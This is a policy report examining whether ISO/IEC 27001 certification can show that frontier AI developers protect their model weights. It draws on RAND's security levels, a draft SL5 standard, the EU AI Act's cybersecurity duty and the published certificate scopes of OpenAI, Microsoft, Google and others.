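# Using ISO/IEC 27001 Certification as Evidence That Frontier AI Model Weights Are Protected

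## Model weights, ISO/IEC 27001 and the EU duty to protect them

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Any organisation can adopt it and have an outside auditor certify its compliance. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models hold such certificates. They also hold the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and the part most worth stealing. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection, and an existing certificate is an obvious piece of evidence to offer a regulator. How much it proves depends on what weights are, what the auditor certifies and what the law requires.

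### What a thief gets

A large language model performs a long series of calculations on text. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and training adjusts them over enormous quantities of data until the output becomes useful. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that the files of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) run to terabytes. That is a lot of data to move across a network unnoticed, but it fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

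Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer needs data and engineering on top of the computing power. Someone who already has a copy of the weights needs only the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for older models, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

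Theft also prevents the developer from supervising how the model is used. Ordinary customers reach a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can't do this with a copy running on somebody else's machines.

The developer also cannot undo the theft. A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does to its own copy, and each stolen copy can be copied again. A better model next year will make the stolen one less valuable, but the thief will still have it. RAND counts at least one such theft of a leading model, and perhaps two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

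Weights are in some ways convenient to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are discrete files that a company can gather on a small number of secured servers, and most people who use a model never need to read them. But a commercial model has to be online to answer its customers, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the weights and lock them away. If a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, it no longer has any reason to guard its own copy, so the problem concerns models whose developers mean to keep them closed.

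### What kind of standard ISO/IEC 27001 is

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, calls ISO/IEC 27001 the world's best-known standard for information security management systems. An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its information security. The standard covers how to manage security. It does not describe how to build a secure server, and it has no chapter for any particular industry. The current edition, from 2022, is 19 pages long. IEC (2022), the electrotechnical body that publishes the standard jointly with ISO, describes its requirements as generic and applicable to every organisation "regardless of type, size or nature", so a frontier AI developer works from the same requirements as any other company.

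An organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses cover, in order, the organisation's context and the management system's scope, leadership, planning (including risk assessment), resources and training, operation, performance evaluation, and improvement.

Annex A works differently. It lists 93 reference controls, meaning individual security measures, in four groups:

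| Group | Controls | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Agreements with suppliers |
| People | 8 | Screening before employment |
| Physical | 14 | Entry to buildings and secure areas |
| Technological | 34 | Access restrictions, logging, encryption |

The previous edition, from 2013, had 114 controls. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the revision added 11 controls and introduced few new requirements in clauses 4 to 10, so the standard's core management requirements have hardly changed.

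A certified company must consider all 93 controls in Annex A, but it does not have to implement them all. *Accelerating Innovation and Building Trust With Certification to ISO/IEC 27001* (2025), a brochure from BSI, the British body whose earlier standard became the basis of ISO/IEC 27001, explains that organisations should omit the controls they do not need. They can also add controls. The certification company DQS reads the notes to clause 6.1.3 as presenting a list of possible controls, which an organisation may supplement from other sources. Depending on its risk assessment, an AI developer could add protections for weights that Annex A never mentions, or argue that some listed control is unnecessary.

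### From risk assessment to certificate

An AI developer seeking certification first defines its scope: the sites, systems, services and activities that the certificate will cover. The developer then identifies the risks to information within that scope, how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The standard groups these harms as losses of confidentiality (only the right people can see the information), integrity (nobody has corrupted it) or availability (it is there when needed). The theft of model weights is an unusually complete loss of confidentiality.

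For each risk it is unwilling to accept, the developer chooses a treatment, usually one or more controls. The aim, according to guidance from the Australian government department DEWR, is to reduce the likelihood or impact to an acceptably low level. The developer checks its selection against Annex A and records the result in a Statement of Applicability. According to BSI, this document gives the reason for including or excluding each reference control and the organisation's progress on each, which may be "not started".

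ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Companies called certification bodies audit organisations and issue them. Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies are competent, although ISO notes that a certification body may lawfully operate without accreditation. A certificate lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026) describes a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end of the cycle.

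An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is short. A typical example is *Research Results* (2025), which the certification body CIRQ issued to a market research firm of the same name. It describes the systems covered, including cloud desktops, file storage, and the finance and personnel systems. It also gives a certificate number, an expiry date in December 2028, and a reference to version 2.2 of the firm's Statement of Applicability. Anyone who wants to know which controls the firm adopted has to obtain that statement.

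### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says a company "is ISO 27001 certified" may mean that its management system conforms to the standard, that its security controls work, or that those controls are enough to stop a particular attacker. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

A developer worried about stolen passwords might require everyone who logs in to the servers holding its weights to use a physical security key. For its management system to conform to ISO/IEC 27001, the developer must, among other things, assess the risk, list the control in its Statement of Applicability, and have managers review the arrangement periodically. It can do all of this and the control can still fail, for example because forty engineers still have a temporary exemption from last spring. Even if nobody is exempt and the control works as designed, it won't stop an intelligence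 service that recruits an engineer who has a key.

The inference is no better in reverse. A company could have excellent security and no certificate, simply because it never hired an auditor.

Descriptions of certification often move from saying that an organisation has a system for managing risk towards saying that the system works. ISO says conformity means that an organisation has put in place a system to manage risks to its data, but the same page adds that such a system gives interested parties confidence that risks "are adequately managed". BSI, which sells audits, says its certification audit ensures that every aspect of the system conforms and is effective, and takes a certificate to mean that a "robust" system is in place. These claims are not exactly wrong, since an auditor who looks at records, interviews staff and comes back every year does learn something about whether controls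 work. But "adequately" and "robust" have no fixed meaning until somebody specifies the attacker, and under ISO/IEC 27001 the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

Whether controls are enough depends on what they protect and from whom. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what security an organisation would probably need to secure a given asset against an adversary with a given capability. For a closed frontier model, the asset is the weights. The adversary could be anyone from an amateur to the most capable state in the world, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of weights along that range. The certificate of Research Results, a market research firm, describes the asset in some detail but does not specify an adversary's capability. Nobody would expect it to, since the firm's clients want to know that it takes care of their data.

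The standard can still help protect weights. RAND says existing information security frameworks provide strong foundations for a security plan, but it found that developers and policymakers lacked a shared language for connecting security measures to particular threats and outcomes.

### The duty in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 55(1)(d) requires only that the provider of such a model "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Holistic AI's *Article 55*, which its publisher checked against the EU's consolidated text, shows that this wording has not changed since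 adoption.

The article neither mentions weights nor explains "adequate". The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own, give more detail. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists dangers that providers should consider, including accidental leakage, unauthorised release, cyberattacks and model theft. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", and extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duty is the same whether the provider supplies the model alone or embedded in another product.

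Recital 115 can support both sides of the argument about certificates. The means of protection it lists include operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, access controls and "established solutions", and much of that list overlaps with the topics in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. But the recital also calls for measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks involved. For a model that a foreign intelligence service might want, this could mean much more than ordinary good practice.

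The legal duty applies to a model and the machines it runs on, while a certificate covers a management system within a scope that the organisation has set. If that scope leaves out the cluster on which the developer trains its models, the certificate may still be valid but irrelevant to the weights stored there.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained enforcement powers a year later, including powers to demand information and access to models and to order recalls, and models already on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or, once one exists, a harmonised European standard. Those that do neither must satisfy the Commission that their own means of compliance are adequate.

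### Why reuse the certificate

A major advantage of ISO/IEC 27001 is that its certification system already exists. SGS (2025), one of the large certification companies, reports more than 96,700 certificates covering over 179,000 sites. The standard has trained auditors, accreditation bodies that oversee them, and customers who know what to ask for. A new scheme for AI weights would have to build all of this before issuing its first certificate. Few companies train frontier models, so those few would carry most of the cost.

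The certificates are also accepted across borders. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", with no need for repeated assessment. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from the new organisation that its Australian member published, offers regulators a model clause under which accredited bodies must have issued the certificates "for the relevant standard and scope". Without mutual recognition, a developer that sells the same model in Europe, America and Asia could face a separate security inspection for each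 government.

According to BSI, India already requires organisations that run critical infrastructure to demonstrate compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, so the EU would not be the first to rely on the standard. A developer that had to set up a parallel system for the AI Act might well end up with two sets of policies and two risk registers that its security team would have to reconcile.

These are good reasons, mostly to do with efficiency. International recognition lets a regulator in one country rely on an audit done in another, but the audit is still of a management system and does not test defences against state hackers. Supporters of reuse can answer that nobody proposes to rely on the certificate alone, because a developer can add guidance written for AI, such as ISO/IEC 27090, which deals with security threats to AI systems. The question is therefore whether an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate,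 combined with such guidance, can show that the weights of the most capable models are adequately protected, including against the well-resourced states that have most reason to steal them.

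## What it takes to keep weights from state attackers

The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report are widely used to match the protection of weights to particular attackers. To define them, RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and collected published evidence of past attacks. It used both to estimate what attackers of different strengths can do, and then which defences would probably stop them.

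### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
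| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access (insiders have fewer resources but real access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
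| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of several classes. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. To work out which class it faces, a developer therefore has to guess how much a government wants its model, and that may change with the next model.

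The budgets can also make attacks by states look more expensive than they are. Analysts often rate a system's security by the price of breaking in, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a tool for taking over the Chrome browser. But states stockpile and reuse such tools, as RAND points out, so attacking one more target may cost them far less.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to copying the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking an access control system, and bypassing it, perhaps by finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. The other five are human intelligence (bribing or blackmailing employees, or getting a spy hired), supply chain attacks, physical access, eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching protected networks, and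 attacks specific to AI. Physical attacks range up to armed break-ins and military takeover. AI-specific attacks include model extraction, in which an attacker imitates a model by querying it, without accessing the weight files.

RAND normally listed a technique only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work, or when several experts testified to real uses that had never become public. Some of the techniques are cheap; a $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

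The experts scored the feasibility of each technique for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score reflects how likely a single operation is to use the technique successfully against an average technology company with only SL1 security. If the technique is meant to defeat a particular defence, the score assumes that the company has that defence. Success means real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other techniques to obtain them. Repeated attempts raise the overall risk. For example, if one attempt has a 10% chance of working, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

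The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded scores that known cases contradicted. Eight techniques scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only defended itself against criminals could reasonably have no protection against any of them.

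### The five security levels

Each security level describes the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. RAND generally put a measure in the level matching the lowest attacker class that can use the technique it counters, then adjusted the lists over several rounds with its experts. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services and commercial security products sensibly. It includes multifactor authentication, access logs and fairly frequent software updates. SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere. The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. Staff need hardware security keys for sensitive actions, and outsiders review the company's security. SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks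 to a company at that level.

SL3 covers insiders and outsiders who pass as insiders. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. An elite outside team, with access to designs and code, tries to break in. The developer also secures its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and needs two independent layers of security.

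At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and the ability to find zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. The developer also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and maintains four independent layers of security.

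SL5 requires eight layers of security. Outside production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody approaches them unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought that off-the-shelf products could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, which is more cautious than the "can likely thwart" it uses for SL1 to SL4.

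A high average level of protection does not help much, because an attacker needs only one route to the weights. Excellent protection against hacking, for example, doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery.

### How ordinary standards fit in

RAND includes existing security standards among the requirements for its security levels. At SL3, developers implement NIST SP 800-171, the US standards agency's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, or an equivalent. RAND also expects SL3 developers to later adopt CMMC 2.0 Level 3, the top level of the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its controls come from NIST SP 800-53. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that required for top secret intelligence.

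RAND's overview of SL3 lists about forty new measures, and the two standards are two of them. A company that fully implements NIST SP 800-171 has therefore met one part of SL3 and still needs the others, including the restricted interfaces and the elite attack team. The overview doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27001. The words "or equivalent" would let a developer offer its ISO programme in place of NIST SP 800-171 if the two covered the same requirements, but the developer would still have to prove the other SL3 measures separately.

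RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed security levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This makes them easier to fit to different businesses, but organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what robust security needs. That flexibility is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but RAND sees a problem when the rest of society would share the damage. A company can follow a flexible framework's instructions and still be insecure, while a prescriptive framework can distract it from its particular needs. RAND's own security levels lean towards the prescriptive, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

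### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft standard, version 0.1, for the top security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who do not necessarily endorse the whole text. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

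This section considers attackers in OC5, RAND's highest category, and mainly concerns a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get a larger share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access.

This matters because the design depends on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network supports training and internal use, but a model that answers customers over the internet couldn't run on it. The draft therefore leaves open how to serve a commercial model to the public at SL5, a problem RAND had already identified. RAND recommended developing special hardware modules for this purpose.

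The isolated network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals, must be inside one. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and researchers cannot enter commands interactively. Most other research, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, takes place in the rest of the isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single building, but the wider network can span several sites connected by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

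The last line of defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, which slows a thief down even if nobody notices the theft. It works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about 185 days, but the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text every second. An OC5 attacker might wait six months. At a tenth of the speed, the theft would take five years, and the connection could still carry about 3,000 tokens a second. These figures are illustrative, since Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a limit.

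It also slows down the developer. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a company that trains one model across several distant data centres might have to stop or find a very different way to do it. The paper lists this among its main open questions.

The draft's requirements for buildings draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so both the rooms and the racks that hold the weights need shielding. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

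Staff are vetted at five levels, depending on their access to weights and critical systems. Higher levels carry more intrusive obligations, such as reporting foreign contacts and giving notice of travel. People at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, but never alone. Everyone else needs an escort for the entire visit. Important operations on the weights need approval from two people.

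The chips that run AI models must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer they are installed in. They need to block that computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange with other chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. Current products do not meet all these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers do not design for physical attacks. Even a chip that allows only approved operations might leak data if an attacker combines those operations. Manufacturers have to build in protection before they finalise a chip's design, so developers need to request it years before the chips go on sale.

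### Filling in the blanks of NIST SP 800-53

The control section of the draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, which reprints selected controls from that catalogue and adds SL5 instructions to each. The draft gives three reasons for this format: high-security organisations already rely on the catalogue, companies that use it can adopt the additions easily, and the overlay shows exactly what SL5 adds to existing practice.

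For example, NIST's control on exfiltration (taking data out without permission) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it as often as the organisation chooses. Two companies with very different security could both claim to meet that requirement. The SL5 version adds the physical limit on bandwidth, set according to the size of the model and the threat. A general catalogue can therefore include protection against the most capable states, but someone has to add the stricter requirements. The same may be true of the controls in ISO/IEC 27001.

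The NIST SP 800-53 catalogue does not cover every requirement in the draft. It has no direct equivalent to the rules for constructing secure rooms, for example, so the draft puts those in a separate chapter. The draft is also only a partial overlay. A complete version would build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High and other government frameworks.

### What companies may be unable to do alone

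Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough. A developer can ask job candidates to complete a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and can check the answers against lawfully available private sources. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. They are also unsure how far employers in California and Illinois can monitor staff, because state law can restrict it.

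Some security equipment is also hard for private companies to get. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but they are available only to the government and its contractors. Companies need government contracts to use the Trusted Foundry programme, which supplies trustworthy chips.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the finished building. The draft leaves open the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

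*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also calls for government involvement. The more than 20 experts and officials consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states as the most important priority. The paper recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with developers and fund security that no single company could justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses this and says that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. That interest bears more directly on the calls for testing and auditing than on deterrence, which Irregular does not sell.

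### Where developers stand now

The latest estimates put leading developers at about SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fairly full account of the story. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the assessments placed both companies below SL3.

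Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to any precise score, since an outsider can't see most of the measures on RAND's lists. But Anthropic's own account supports the main point. In a risk report in August, as Faisal recounts, the company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4. It said that sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

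The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes security at frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. An older blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. These estimates come from different observers with different information, so the gap between them is weak evidence of progress. None of the estimates puts a developer at SL4, the lowest level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states.

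### Do the levels rest on anything solid?

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting the rate at which data leaves, which the SL5 draft relies on heavily, was the subject of "heated debate" over both its effectiveness and its cost.

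Estimating what state attackers can do arguably requires judgement, because successful state operations tend to stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public incidents would therefore understate the threat. This secrecy is a good reason to consult people with inside knowledge, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what those people say.

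A better reply is to separate the definition of a RAND level from its list of measures. Each definition specifies an attacker, so a developer can adopt it as a goal while disagreeing with RAND about how to reach it. Google DeepMind takes roughly this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that it uses RAND's goals without committing to RAND's measures.

The experts' disagreement also matters less for certificates than one might expect. If the most optimistic experts are right and the SL3 measures stop every attacker, a developer would still have to show that it had those measures, which go well beyond the standards RAND lists among them. If the most pessimistic are right, no certificate could show that weights are safe from a state's top-priority operations.

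### Is the highest level worth its cost?

RAND expects SL4 to demand much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and some SL5 measures to take years. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that the harm to innovation from higher levels isn't justified for some risks, and that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. The worry is that a developer that isolates its researchers while its competitors carry on as before may fall behind, and the world's best model would then belong to a developer with weaker security.

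RAND's answer is partly that it defines the levels without saying which one to choose. A developer can reserve the strictest measures for its most dangerous models, and the SL5 draft applies only to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. Better tools also reduce the burden. Researchers who can query a model through a secure interface may never need to handle its weights, so tighter access need not stop their work. The Task Force also proposes preparing for SL5 now without necessarily putting it into effect. According to MATS, a research training programme with a mentor from the group, the team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Prototypes should give a better idea of the cost than expert opinion can, though they won't show whether suitable chips will be available in time.

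Because none of this removes the competitive problem, some people want governments to step in. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should be required to. A legal requirement would bind competitors in the same jurisdiction equally, but it would not cover developers elsewhere, and SL5 would remain technically impossible until the hardware exists.

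## What AI developers' certificates cover

A certificate is evidence that model weights are protected only if its scope includes the places where they are stored. The leading developers have published little about the scope of their certificates, and most of what they have published concerns products they sell to businesses.

### How an organisation draws the boundary

Clause 4.3 of the standard requires an organisation to define the scope of its management system in writing. The organisation has to consider its circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and how its work depends on other organisations. The scope doesn't have to include the whole company or its most valuable asset.

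Under ISO's definition, an "organisation" can be part of a company, so a developer could certify only the teams that run its commercial service and treat its research division much like an outside supplier. The certified teams would have to manage what they receive from the researchers, including new models, but the auditor would have little reason to examine how the researchers protect the copies they keep.

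A narrow scope is often sensible, because a business customer mainly wants to know about the service that handles its data, and certifying one service is faster and cheaper than certifying everything a company does. The company chooses the scope, and auditors check that it is coherent.

A certificate usually describes the boundary in a sentence or two and a list of sites. One that the certification body Schellman issued to the telecoms company Lumen has a scope sentence listing services such as managed networks and colocation, followed by seven pages of locations. Such certificates don't normally list the information inside the boundary, so readers have to infer from the services and sites whether model weights are included.

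### Where the copies are

While a model is training, the cluster regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load these checkpoints over the company's research network to test, refine or study the model. The developer's staff may then use the finished model internally. If the developer releases the model, it also copies the weights to the servers that handle customer requests.

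A product scope clearly covers only those last servers. The newest model may first spend months in the training clusters, checkpoint storage, research network and internal deployments, and some models never leave them. A thief who wants a developer's best weights would therefore have good reason to look there.

### OpenAI's scope

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the certificate as covering a management system for "OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". (The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.) OpenAI's newer *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, marks six products as within the scope of all three of its audit programmes for businesses, one of which is ISO/IEC 27001. The six are the API, the coding assistant Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers. The list has no entry for the consumer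 version of ChatGPT, for training or for research.

This establishes that the certified system covers the services customers pay for, but it doesn't fully establish that training is excluded. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* refers to the management systems "supporting" the API and two versions of ChatGPT, and one could argue that a training cluster supports the API because the API depends on a trained model.

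The narrower reading is more natural, partly because OpenAI apparently mentions models and the work of producing them when it wants to include them. Another of its management systems covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as both producer and provider of AI. That system follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI. Its broader scope doesn't show that the weights are protected, however, because the standard is about governing AI responsibly, and an organisation can do that without an audit of who can copy its checkpoints.

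### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's certificate has the broadest wording. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) covers Microsoft's Azure cloud and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". It lists more than 200 services and data centres on six continents. The services include Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to train models, and Azure Singularity, which schedules AI jobs. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through a listed service, the Azure OpenAI Service, so some copies of OpenAI's weights may be within the certified scope.

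The certificate, which expired in June 2026, shows that a scope can extend beyond the finished product. But "development" here means the development of online services. If Microsoft trained its own model on a separate research cluster, this wording would not clearly cover the cluster.

Microsoft's British subsidiary has a separate certificate from BSI, valid until March 2028. Its scope is mostly a list of departments, including "Azure Cloud & AI" and human resources. A statement that Microsoft's AI business is certified could refer to either certificate, and neither mentions weights.

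Google's wording is narrower, although it covers many sites. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) limits the scope to "Enterprise Customers" and to the common systems behind "selected production infrastructure" at more than 100 data centres, plus a long list of offices. The list includes London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but that doesn't show that the research done there is in scope. The certificate defers to an internal manual for the exact boundary, so whether a cluster that trains the next Gemini model counts as "selected production infrastructure" depends on that manual.

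That certificate expired in May 2024. A related document from EY CertifyPoint (2025) shows that Google's cloud platform has a certificate valid until May 2027. In a certificate for Google's advertising products, EY CertifyPoint (2025) again limited the scope to enterprise customers. Google Cloud's current list of certified services, dated 16 July 2026, includes the Gemini app, the rented computers and storage on which customers can train their own models, and a service for using generative models. The list has no entry for Google's own training or research.

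### Developers that publish less

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. It doesn't give the scope there, and offers copies of its compliance documents on request. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) covers only ISO/IEC 42001. Mistral states that it complies with ISO/IEC 27001. It doesn't give the scope with that statement either, and also offers its reports on request.

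xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has not publicly named an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in its security documentation. xAI's *Security*, updated in May 2026, mentions only SOC 2, an American type of audit report on a service company's controls, and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to a portal for the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a questionnaire about the chatbot Grok. A job advert, SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer*, includes ISO/IEC 27001 among the frameworks that the new employee would implement and have audited. The company may be working towards a certificate, or may already have one that it shows only in confidence.

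Meta advertises an ISO/IEC 27001 certification for Meta Horizon managed services, which businesses use to manage virtual reality headsets. A regulator would learn nothing about Meta's AI models from the fact that Meta holds this certificate.

None of these seven companies has clearly stated in public that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its own frontier training clusters, research network, checkpoint storage and internal deployments. Those systems may still be secure. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, for example, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, both meant to protect weights from non-state attackers. That report is more informative about weight security than the existence of the certificate.

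### Documents that could settle it

OpenAI's portal includes its Statement of Applicability. This could help show what the certificate covers, because the reasons for including or excluding a control often reveal which systems the company had in mind. A developer that excluded controls on software development probably did not have its training systems in scope. But a company can include all 93 controls without saying which systems they apply to. Google included all 93 in 2024, and it is still unclear whether its certificate covers its training clusters.

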